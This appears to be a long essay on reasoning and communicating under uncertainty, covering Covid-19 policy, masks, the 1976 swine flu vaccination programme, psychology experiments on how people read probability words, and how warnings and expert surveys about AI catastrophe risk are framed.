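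By January 23, human-to-human transmission was no longer in doubt. WHO's *Statement on the meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* (2020) reports that it "is occurring", and gives a preliminary estimate that each patient infected between 1.4 and 2.5 others. One case would lead to about 29 new cases in the tenth round of infection at the low end of that range, and about 9,500 at the high end. Several members still thought it too early to declare an international emergency, "given its restrictive and binary nature". The committee could only choose between an emergency and no emergency, so it had no way to express moderate concern. WHO declared the emergency a week later.

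According to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*, an independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought there was a case for assuming that any new respiratory virus of this type spreads between people unless the evidence specifically indicates otherwise. That seems right for measures such as isolating patients and protecting nurses, which do little harm if the assumption is wrong, but it's much less obvious for closing borders.

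### Acting without data

On January 26, when China had already restricted travel for tens of millions of people, *Systemic risk of pandemic via novel pathogens* (Norman, Bar-Yam and Taleb, 2020) called the outbreak an "extreme fat-tailed process" and attributed this to the many connections between people in the modern world. In such a process, a few enormous events do most of the damage, so the average of past outbreaks is a poor guide to the next one. The paper called for governments to restrict travel early, while little was known about the virus.

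Their reasoning relies on a version of the precautionary principle for risks of ruin, meaning losses from which nobody recovers. A society that takes a 1% chance of ruin a hundred times has about a 37% chance of surviving. On this view, governments shouldn't use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for such risks.

The arithmetic is correct, but someone still has to show that a particular virus could cause ruin. Covid-19 killed millions of people but did not come close to ending humanity. The three were right about the danger of waiting, and a cost-benefit analysis could have supported early travel limits without invoking ruin. If the mere possibility of ruin were enough, governments would have to shut down travel for every new pathogen, including the many that never spread widely.

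In *A fiasco in the making?* (2020), John Ioannidis, a professor of medicine at Stanford, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same lack of data. He warned on March 17 that the response might be "a once-in-a-century evidence fiasco" because nobody knew how many people had the virus. Science-Based Medicine's *This would translate to about 10,000 deaths* reprints his best-known calculation. If 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those died, about 10,000 people would die, too few to stand out in the ordinary flu statistics.

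He also gave a pessimistic scenario, in which 60% of the world's population caught the virus and 1% of those died. In the United States that would mean about 2 million deaths. Someone who gave the pessimistic scenario a 10% chance and the mild one 90% should have expected about 207,000 deaths, nearly all of them from the scenario they thought unlikely. The lack of data was therefore a strong reason to act, unless acting would do comparable harm.

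In the passage that MedicalBrief reproduces, Ioannidis warned that the consequences of lockdowns lasting months or years were "entirely unknown", and wanted some data before anyone decided to "jump off the cliff". This is a fair demand to make of a drastic measure. Austin Bradford Hill likewise wanted very strong evidence before making people give up smoking. But waiting for evidence was riskier with Covid than with smoking, because infections could double every few days. One reply to Ioannidis, listed in Links Medicus' *Editorial by John P.A. Ioannidis* (2020), was titled "We know enough now to act decisively against Covid-19".

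Other people presented Ioannidis's position as firmer than it was. The Daily Wire's *Stanford Professor* (2020) said that "data indicates we're severely overreacting", although he had called the data "utterly unreliable". According to Scientific American's *The Ioannidis Affair*, an article to which the magazine later attached a long list of corrections, fellow researchers also seized on his low figure. He later abandoned his agnosticism himself, though. Science-Based Medicine, a severe critic, reports that he predicted 40,000 American deaths that season, a number the country soon passed.

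Norman and his colleagues were discussing early travel limits in January, and Ioannidis was discussing long lockdowns in March, so a person could agree with both. The British experience suggests that the two views are compatible. The UK Covid Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) concluded that lockdowns had saved lives but had become inevitable only because of what governments did and failed to do beforehand. The inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called February 2020 a "lost month", according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*. Governments that wait for evidence before taking a mild measure may have to take a severe one later, with evidence that isn't much better.

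### Masks

On February 29, 2020, the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told Americans on Twitter to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus. He added that health workers needed them. Many people found the two statements hard to reconcile, though a mask might well do more for a nurse than for a shopper.

In his Slate Star Codex essay *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander says he first suspected that officials were lying about masks to save them for hospitals. He changed his mind because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had given similar advice in earlier outbreaks, when it had no need to mislead anyone. He instead blames a habit in medicine of treating anything not proven to work in several good randomised trials as if it doesn't work.

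Doctors have a reason to want randomised trials. Observational studies once suggested that hormone replacement therapy protected women from heart disease, but randomised trials then found that it raised the risk. Alexander takes this example from a joke article in a medical journal about the lack of randomised trials of parachutes. He put the chance that masks worked at perhaps 80%, and thought that was more than enough to justify wearing "some silly cloth over your face".

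Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, and four colleagues made a similar case in the *BMJ* that April. They argued that masks were cheap and might prevent many deaths, so governments should apply the precautionary principle and encourage people to wear them without waiting for better trials. The CDC had begun recommending cloth masks six days earlier, and WHO followed in June.

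Critics, including the health researcher Graham Martin, answered that the same principle could justify caution about masks, because nobody had shown that telling a whole population to wear them was harmless. People might feel safer and stop keeping their distance, or become hostile to anyone who couldn't wear one. These objections were reasonable, but the critics had little evidence that the harms would be large, and a government could withdraw the advice if they turned out to be.

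Two large trials followed. In Denmark, researchers advised about half of roughly 6,000 people to wear surgical masks outside the home for a month, at a time when few Danes did. Of those who finished, 42 in the mask group caught the virus (1.8%), compared with 53 in the other group (2.1%). The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of infections. If masks prevented a fifth of infections, a trial of that size would have missed the effect about four times in five. The trial also couldn't show whether wearing a mask protects other people, which was one of the main reasons for recommending masks.

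The trial in Bangladesh randomised 600 villages instead of individuals. In half of them, researchers handed out free masks and promoted them, which raised the share of people wearing one properly from 13% to 42%. The villages with the campaign had about 9% fewer people with both symptoms and antibodies, and those given surgical masks had about 11% fewer. A reanalysis by Maria Chikina and colleagues found that staff, who knew which villages were which, had enrolled different numbers of people in the two groups. The imbalance was about as large as the effect, so the result is weaker than it first looked.

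In January 2023 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of ways to slow respiratory viruses, which included both trials.

| Evidence | Number of people | Risk with masks, compared with 1 without | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2020 | 4,862 who finished | 0.82 (odds ratio) | 0.54 to 1.23 |
| Bangladesh, 2021 | about 342,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Cochrane, 2023: nine trials, flu-like or Covid-like illness | about 277,000 | 0.95 | 0.84 to 1.09 |

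Cochrane's confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from a 16% reduction in illness to a 9% increase, so it excludes a large benefit from mask programmes but not a modest one. The New York Times headlined Bret Stephens's column about the review "The Mask Mandates Did Nothing". Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, responded that it was misleading to claim the review showed that masks don't work, and called the results "inconclusive".

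Stephens wasn't solely to blame. The reviewers had written that masks "probably" make little or no difference, which is a firmer claim than calling the evidence inconclusive, and their lead author, Tom Jefferson, told an interviewer that there was "just no evidence that they make any difference". The trials mostly tested whether giving people masks or advice to wear them reduces illness. Many of those people didn't wear the masks, so the trials are weaker evidence of what a mask does for someone who keeps it on.

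A small effect would still have mattered. In a country expecting 100,000 deaths, a 10% reduction in infections might save about 10,000 people, and the trials can't exclude an effect of that size. So Greenhalgh and Alexander's case for cheap masks still mostly holds after the trials, although anyone who promised that masks would stop the pandemic was wrong.

### Acting on moderate odds

Most of Alexander's essay is about why so few people prepared for the pandemic. He doesn't think they should have predicted it. On February 20, 2020, a group of forecasters with excellent records gave only a 3% chance that confirmed cases would exceed 200,000 a month later, which they did. The American stock market had reached a record high on February 12. Alexander admits he didn't predict the pandemic either.

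His complaint is that people heard "probably not a disaster" and did nothing. He compares this with an old survey he ran on a forum about probabilistic reasoning, some of whose members had paid to have their brains frozen after death. Frequent users, many of whom had paid, gave the procedure a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in it gave 15%. The people who signed up weren't more optimistic, but they thought a 12% chance of a second life was worth the price. (The survey wasn't a careful experiment, and the two groups surely differed in other ways.)

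In the same way, he argues, a 10% or 20% chance of a devastating pandemic was enough to justify quarantines and social distancing. Journalists who relied on reassuring experts should have asked them how confident they were. If the answer was 90%, the headline should have been the 10% chance of disaster. He praises the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on February 6 that the virus "likely won't be a nightmare pandemic" but that nobody could rule one out, and urged readers to stock up on supplies. That was good advice even though her prediction turned out to be wrong.

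Alexander doesn't show that experts in February believed the risk was 10% or 20%. The only figure he gives from that month is the forecasters' 3%, which was the probability of reaching a number of cases by a certain date, not of a catastrophe at any time. If the best estimate for a catastrophe had also been 3%, the case for buying tests and protective equipment would still have been strong, but the case for closing schools would have been much weaker. He's right that people should have asked for a probability, but it's less clear that the answer would have been as high as his argument requires.

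Alexander also chose the people he praises after seeing what happened, though he makes some allowance for this. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci warned early about Covid-19, but in 2014 she had given a similar warning about Ebola, citing a CDC projection of up to a million cases. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because she said only that it *might* be terrible and that people should prepare. That's fair for one warning, but if someone gave a hundred such warnings and none came true, we should conclude that their "might" meant very little.

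### The swine flu programme of 1976

Early in 1976 a recruit at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, went on an overnight hike while ill and died. He and several others had a swine flu virus related to the one that experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it from one another. Almost nobody under 50 had antibodies. Health officials searched elsewhere and found no other outbreak among people.

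*The Swine Flu Affair*, which Neustadt and Fineberg wrote at the request of a later health secretary, reconstructs what the government did next. On March 10 the CDC's outside advisers met. Most seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but nobody gave a figure at the meeting. The CDC's director, David Sencer, then wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. On March 15 the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, and a senior official answered that it was unknown. Later that morning Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus, according to projections, "will kill one million Americans in 1976".

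In five days, odds of at least 4 to 1 against a pandemic had become a forecast of a million deaths. The officials could have stated the odds, but Sencer and the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, were proud of having refused to, because they thought it unprofessional to give laypeople a figure that rested on judgment. Mathews told Neustadt and Fineberg that an "unknown" probability had to mean more than zero, and that this was enough reason to act if there was time.

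One adviser, Reuel Stallones, explained the decision with a grid of four boxes, showing a pandemic and no pandemic, each with and without a vaccination programme. He saw harm to public health only in the box with a pandemic and no programme, which assumes that a false alarm would do no harm. On that assumption the action threshold is zero, so any possible pandemic justifies vaccinating everyone.

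Whether the vaccination programme was worth its budget depended on the probability of an epidemic. Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) collected experts' estimates and found that an epidemic could cost more than $6 billion if nobody tried to prevent it. By a rough calculation, if the programme would have prevented half that loss, it was worth its budget of about $137 million at any probability above about 4.6%. Some of the advisers' private estimates were below that and others were well above it, so stating them might have started a useful argument. Assuming a 10% probability, Schoenbaum and colleagues found that offering the vaccine to everyone wasn't the best use of money, but that a programme for adults aged 25 and over would pay for itself if more than 59% of them accepted. They published this at the end of September, the day before vaccinations began.

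President Gerald Ford had announced the plan in March, and later said that he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution". The manufacturers refused to release the vaccine until the government protected them from lawsuits. Once vaccinations started, three elderly people died after getting their shots at the same clinic, apparently by coincidence, and the press covered the deaths heavily. Then doctors began reporting Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that is occasionally fatal, among people who had been vaccinated.

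*Guillain-Barre syndrome following vaccination in the National Influenza Immunization Program* (1979) counts 1,098 patients who developed the syndrome between October 1976 and January 1977, of whom 532 had recently had the vaccine. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway. The estimated extra risk for adults was just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 400 cases among 40 million people, and most of it fell within five weeks of vaccination. Officials suspended the programme on December 16. By then there was still no swine flu for the vaccine to protect against, so even a small risk was hard to justify.

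### A bad decision or a bad outcome

Both sensible and foolish decisions can turn out well or badly. A careful driver, for example, can be hit by a drunk one. We therefore have to judge the swine flu decision by what the officials knew in March 1976 and what else they could have done.

Compared with doing nothing, the programme looks defensible. Neustadt and Fineberg put the risk of death from the side effect at about one in two million, so vaccinating all 213 million Americans would have killed about 107 people. Suppose there was a 2% chance of a pandemic that killed 100,000 Americans, about the usual estimate for the 1968 flu, and that the vaccine would have saved half of them. The programme would then have saved 1,000 lives on average, roughly nine times as many as the side effect would have killed. Nobody knew about the side effect in March, but some people would have gone ahead even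 if they had known.

But the officials had other options. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their book, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that "in the absence of manifest danger, all-out action was a mistake". They argue that Sencer should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to inject the whole country. Only the first had to be made within about two weeks, before manufacturers lost their supply of fertilised eggs. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and set a trigger for using it, such as a second outbreak of a certain size. One adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked at the March meeting what evidence would make the officials stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him.

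In *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, Sencer and Millar (2006) defend the decision, which they had helped to carry out. They feared that a stockpile would come too late, because flu could cross the country by plane within days and a vaccine takes about two weeks to work. A quiet spring wasn't reassuring either, since the first outbreak in 1918 came months before the disease became widespread. They think that when people could die, it is better to err by doing too much than too little. They concede that starting vaccinations on the evidence from Fort Dix alone is open to serious question. They also write that the CDC deliberately played down 1918 in the memo, but the 1918 death toll is among the first facts that Sencer listed there.

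Neustadt and Fineberg have the better case, mainly because Sencer didn't give his superiors a fair chance to consider the stockpile. Skeptical state officials said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a second outbreak. Nobody can know whether that would have been fast enough. If the true odds were near 20%, even a short delay could have caused more deaths than the side effect did, and Sencer's plan might have been the right one. But he could have made that argument openly, with numbers, instead of pressing for a single yes or no.

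The false alarm also hurt the CDC's reputation, a harm that the grid of four boxes left out. The CDC had been one of the few government agencies that reporters trusted almost completely, and Neustadt and Fineberg expected people to take its next warning as another false alarm. *Managing and Reducing Uncertainty in an Emerging Influenza Pandemic* (Ghani, Ferguson and colleagues, 2009) describes early action as accepting a small, nearly certain harm for an uncertain chance of preventing a much larger one. In 1976 the harm to the agency's reputation was certain only if no pandemic came. Almost everyone Sencer heard from thought a pandemic less likely than not, but the flu specialist Edwin Kilbourne thought one very likely.

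The absence of a pandemic is very weak evidence about whether 2% or 20% was the better estimate. If ten governments each prepare for a 10% risk, about nine will probably look foolish afterwards. Likewise, the arrival of Covid-19 doesn't prove that everyone who doubted it in January 2020 was careless. Hindsight is more useful for finding out how much harm each mistake did. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025), from lawyers who represent bereaved families, reports the British inquiry's estimate that locking down a week earlier, on March 16, would have prevented 48% of deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000. The estimate comes from a model, and it shows how much the delay mattered if the model is right. Whether the delay was unreasonable depends on what ministers could have known on March 16.

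Records from the time can also show why people made a decision, which we can't infer from its outcome. In 1976, WHO advised countries to wait and see. Dehner (2010), in *WHO Knows Best?*, found that this policy was driven by limits on how much vaccine member countries could produce. The advice looks wise now, but if the virus had spread, most of those countries would have had no vaccine, and people would remember the advice as a disaster.

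## Experiments: how people turn a probability into yes or no

The swine flu officials of 1976 were short of time, thinking about 1918 and unwilling to state the odds, so it's hard to say which of these led them to turn a possibility into a forecast. Experiments can separate causes like these. Researchers change one word or number, assign people at random to the different versions, and compare their responses. Psychologists have done this with medical tests, climate forecasts and unemployment figures, but much less with AI.

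### Asking more of bad news

Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* describes an experiment in which Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a test strip and waited. The researchers told some people that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. People who believed an unchanged strip meant they had the deficiency waited much longer before accepting the result.

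In another of their experiments, people assessed a student by turning over cards with information about him. They kept turning over cards in search of something nice to say when they liked him, but when they disliked him, according to Decision Science News, they stopped after a few.

Wanting more evidence for bad news can be reasonable. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and a test is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who tests positive has only a 32% chance of having it, while someone who tests negative has a 99.4% chance of being healthy, so only the first needs to test again. This may explain some of the waiting, but it explains the student result less well, unless people had reason to think that likeable students are more able.

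According to the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, people ask "Can I believe this?" when they welcome a claim and "Must I believe this?" when they don't. Almost any claim has some evidence for it, and almost all evidence has flaws, so a person can often answer yes to the first question and no to the second on the same evidence.

Dawson, Gilovich and Regan, in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, tested this with a logic puzzle. Forty-four students at Cornell University filled in a questionnaire that classified them as having either strong or mild emotions. They then had to test a claim that everyone of one type in a certain group had died early. Four cards stood for four people, and the visible sides read "strong emotions", "mild emotions", "early death" and "late death". If the claim was about people with strong emotions, the students needed to turn over "strong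 emotions" and "late death", because only a person with strong emotions who died late could refute it. Most people forget the second card, and only about 20% solve the usual version of the puzzle.

Of the students who tested a claim about their own type, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of those who tested a claim about the other type. In a second experiment, 80 students tested stereotypes. Of those testing an unflattering claim about their own sex or ethnic group, 52% chose correctly, compared with 16% of everyone else. Familiarity doesn't explain the difference, since students testing a *flattering* claim about their own group did no better than the rest.

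These are large effects from small samples. In the first experiment, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 60 percentage points. The second experiment supports the first with different material, but it came from the same researchers at the same university. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along* (2015) later used a version of the puzzle with pundits' claims about the 2012 US election, so it is a related study rather than a replication.

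The students who wanted to reject the claim reasoned better, so the mistake is to be less strict with claims one likes. The puzzle also measures how people look for evidence, not how much they require. Dawson and colleagues say that in other experiments people did choose a stricter standard for claims they wanted to reject, but they cite only manuscripts unpublished at the time. They also report that even reluctant people usually accept a claim when the evidence is strong. If so, wishes should matter most when the evidence is mixed, as it is for AI catastrophe. Someone whose company depends on AI may believe in a 10% risk only if the evidence compels them to, while someone who has campaigned against AI for years may believe in it as long as the evidence allows it.

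### What "very likely" and "could" convey

People can also misread a probability when it is expressed in words. David Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from the UN climate panel's reports to 25 samples of people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Most participants took "very likely", the panel's term for anything above 90%, to mean around 70%, according to Fordham Now, the news service of Budescu's university. In general, people took the panel's terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they also overestimated the probabilities meant by its terms for unlikely events.

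The difference between 70% and 90% is bigger than it looks, because the odds rise from about 2.3 to 1 to 9 to 1. A reader who mistakes one for the other loses as much information as a finding with a likelihood ratio of almost 4 would provide. Some of the gap may be disbelief rather than misreading, because interpretations in Budescu's earlier American research varied with people's politics and views on climate change. The gap also varies between countries. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readings were much further from the panel's definitions and varied more.

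Printing the numbers next to the words helped, and for the most extreme terms it doubled the share of people whose reading matched the panel's definition. Budescu (2016) recommended that the panel print the numbers and let its authors give a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "Likely (65%-75%)".

The word "could" causes a different problem. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, asked people to complete sentences about a range of outcomes. Told that a type of laptop battery lasts between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that it *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but that it *can* last 3.5. They used "can" for the most extreme outcome, which is usually improbable. In a further experiment, people who read such statements thought that the outcome was probable, so they mistook a statement about the limit of what is possible for a forecast.

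Teigen, Filkukova and Hohle (2018) repeated this with climate projections in five experiments, reported in *It can become 5 °C warmer*. The pattern held in Norwegian and English, and for "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can". It also appears outside climate science. Filkukova and Teigen ran five experiments on products such as drugs and cosmetics, reported in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, and found that people judged side effects that "can" occur to be more common than the intended benefits.

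Jacob Coxon's statement in September 2026 that "AI could kill us all" is of this kind. If people read it as they read the climate statements, some will take it to mean a higher probability than the speaker intended, and a sceptic who responds to it as a prediction of doom may sincerely have understood it that way. But nobody seems to have tested this with AI, and readers may discount extinction because it is so strange.

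Sceptics' words are ambiguous too. People normally use "unlikely" for probabilities of roughly 10% to 40%, but Juanchich describes experiments in which they also used it for outcomes with a probability of zero, such as a battery lasting longer than any in the sample. Someone who calls an AI catastrophe "unlikely" might mean that it has a 30% chance or that it can't happen, and we can't know which unless they give a number.

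### Admitting uncertainty

Experts may leave out numbers because they fear that admitting doubt will make their audience trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether admitting doubt reduces trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, 1,122 people read about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and the rest saw a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

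Across all four experiments, the range barely lowered trust in the figure (by 0.15 standard deviations), but the sentence lowered it considerably (by 0.55). A randomly picked person who saw the range would be less trusting than one who saw only the figure about 54% of the time. For someone who saw the sentence, it would be about 65%. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people who produced the figure, while the sentence lowered it slightly.

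It is reasonable for readers to trust a figure a little less after learning that it is inexact. A loss of trust in the source would have been more worrying. Doubling the width of the range also had little effect, perhaps because readers couldn't tell what counts as wide for an unemployment figure. That is less reassuring, because readers who react the same way to a narrow range and a wide one aren't using the information.

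One experiment used migration figures, which are politically contested. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but seeing a range didn't affect them any differently from other people. Van der Bles and colleagues also ran a test on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article on unemployment saw a rate of "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Of these readers, 1,531 answered questions afterwards. Those who saw the range thought the figure was less certain but trusted it about as much as the others did.

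*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with Covid-19 statistics among 10,519 people in 12 countries. A smaller study of 2,309 people in Britain also included forecasts. Some participants read that about 591 people a day would die in the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. The table shows how much trust changed, on a seven-point scale, compared with giving the figure alone.

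| Experiment | Added to the figure | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | a range | −0.21 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| van der Bles and colleagues, first experiment | "some uncertainty" | −1.01 | −0.36 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | a range | −0.15 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | "some uncertainty" | −0.26 | −0.12 |
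| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | a range | +0.11 (not significant) | no significant change |
| Kerr and colleagues, Britain | "some uncertainty" | −0.36 | no significant change |

The results for forecasts were much the same as for current figures. But Kerr and colleagues cite another experiment in which people who saw a range for future Covid deaths trusted scientists less. Averages can also hide disagreement among readers. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies in which ranges made a source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people and dishonest or incompetent to 8–20%.

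Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) found that a range could even increase trust. They gave 1,174 American adults a statement that global warming would raise sea levels by about 4 feet over the next century. When the statement added that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, the share of people with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points higher, according to Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019). Some participants also read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways", and the share of them with high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who saw only the 4-foot estimate.

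In *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, Howe suggests this is because people know from weather reports that forecasts are inexact, so a scientist who admits it sounds credible. That could also explain why ranges didn't increase trust in the other experiments, most of which were about present facts. An exact sea level a hundred years from now is harder to believe than an exact unemployment figure. The storm result is harder to interpret, because the extra sentence said both that the damage was unpredictable and that it would be worse. People may have disliked being told it would be worse.

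Someone who thinks the risk from AI is between 2% and 30% should therefore probably say so, instead of saying that nobody knows. But the ranges in these experiments were for quantities such as deaths or feet of water. A p(doom) of 10% already expresses doubt about the outcome, and a range around it adds doubt about the probability itself. Readers might find that helpful, or they might conclude that the speaker has no idea.

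### The pull of certainty

Even people who understand a probability perfectly may give too much weight to the step from probable to certain. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this the certainty effect in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the certain money. They also offered a choice between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, and 65% chose the chance of the larger sum. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under the usual theory of rational choice nobody's preference should change. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) repeated the choices from *Prospect Theory* with about 4,100 people in 19 countries and found mostly the same patterns, though often weaker.

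Kahneman and Tversky also described a game of Russian roulette in which you can pay to have one bullet removed. Most people would pay much more to go from one bullet to none than from four to three, although both lower the chance of dying by the same amount, one in six. This may partly explain the appeal of demanding that AI be *proven* safe. Reducing a risk from 5% to zero feels like a different kind of achievement from reducing it from 20% to 15%.

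The certainty effect can also make people reject precautions. When the sums in the first choice were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. A precaution against AI risk means a certain loss now, while the catastrophe is only possible, so people may prefer to risk the catastrophe. Precautions that only reduce a risk, such as a safety rule that halves the risk from AI, seem to be especially unattractive. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students about an insurance policy with half the usual premium up front and a 50% chance of covering any loss. If the policy didn't cover the loss, the customer got the premium back. Four out of five refused it, although by the usual theory anyone who finds ordinary insurance barely worth buying should prefer this kind.

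The experiments used hypothetical choices with exact odds. Nobody knows the odds for AI, and people also tend to avoid gambles with unknown odds, which might make them more cautious about AI.

### Experiments on AI warnings

The best experiments on AI warnings tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three of them, run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about either existential risk, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they differed mainly in content.

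Headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a disaster by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently change how people rated present harms, which worried participants more than existential risk in every group. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. In the third, larger experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher. A rough calculation from that experiment's published figures rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points, which is good evidence that one set of headlines doesn't greatly distract people from present harms.

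Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, compared 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaign and policy groups, conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public. But the method only ranks the messages against one another. The lowest-ranked message might still persuade many people, and those who find a message less compelling don't necessarily think it's false.

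They also argue that reminders of death make people defensive, so a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" is likely to fail. Their experiment didn't test that explanation. The Cornell students who faced a claim about their own early death became more sceptical, but they responded by testing the claim properly.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a much bigger change. Eighty-nine people at a Harvard book event answered questions before and after a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and estimates changed most among people who knew least about the subject. There was no control group, and the audience had chosen to come. The estimate was also conditional on unimpeded development, so it isn't a p(doom) in the usual sense.

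None of these studies kept the danger the same and changed only how the warning expressed its probability. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer because it varied wording. Participants answered questions before and after reading packets that described AI systems in either human or neutral terms. Another group read "Doomsday" articles about severe risks, mainly to check whether a single reading could change opinions at all. But the study didn't compare a stated 10% chance with "could" or "will".

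Experiments of that kind on AI seem to be rare, though they would be easy to run. Researchers could give several groups the same article, changing only whether it said AI "could" cause human extinction, had a 10% chance of doing so, or would do so. They could then ask readers to estimate the risk themselves, whether they supported a specific safety rule, and what evidence would change their minds. The last question would show whether a claim of certainty makes people ask for proof.

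### Legislators and long disputes

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of online survey panels. Legislators may react differently because they have advisers, can question witnesses, and answer to parties and voters. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports surveys of officials conducted in 2022 and 2023, but opinion surveys can't show how officials would respond to a differently worded warning.

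The lack of objections from officials doesn't settle this either, because someone who reads "very likely" as 70% doesn't know that they have misread it and so has nothing to object to. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that after Budescu's study came out, N. H. Ravindranath, one of the climate panel's authors, said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the panel's terms and that none had "raised any serious objection".

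Experiments on individuals may also miss effects on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether talk of extinction affects funding, expertise or regulators' attention. A minister with time for only one AI bill might drop the one on bias even if voters were still just as worried about bias.

Time is another difficulty. Participants usually answer within minutes of reading, and nobody knows how long the effects last. By 2024 many of Hoes and Gilardi's participants had probably heard warnings about extinction already, so the experiments measured the effect of hearing slightly more. Trippenbach and colleagues point to polls in which concern about losing control of AI stayed at around 60%, despite three years of prominent warnings. One explanation is that the effect of each warning fades. Another is that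 opposing arguments cancel it out. (Those polls also came before the much larger wave of publicity in autumn 2026.)

In a real dispute, opponents can quote only part of a statement. If a scientist says that the sea could rise by as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, one side can quote the low figure to reassure people and the other can quote the high figure to alarm them. Howe's participants read only the scientists' own statement, so her experiment can't show how much of the extra trust would remain if a campaign quoted half of it.

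## Surveys: what the numbers measure and how far to trust them

At least three surveys of experts have produced a figure of about 10% for some kind of AI disaster, so "experts say 10%" can mean different things. In one survey, the disaster could be as small as a $100 billion loss by 2030. In another, more than a tenth of humanity dies within a five-year period before 2100. In the third, humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its power over the future, with no time limit.

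### 272 experts and 24 risks

Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the survey with the $100 billion limit. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

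Saeri and colleagues emailed people from a database of authors and conference attendees, asked them to nominate colleagues, used their own contacts, and let others volunteer through a public form. Of the 826 people they invited by email or through a colleague, 163 (20%) took part. All participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to AI risk work. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who study AI risk for a living and volunteer for a survey about it may well be more worried than other AI experts. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so some estimates come from as few as 34 people.

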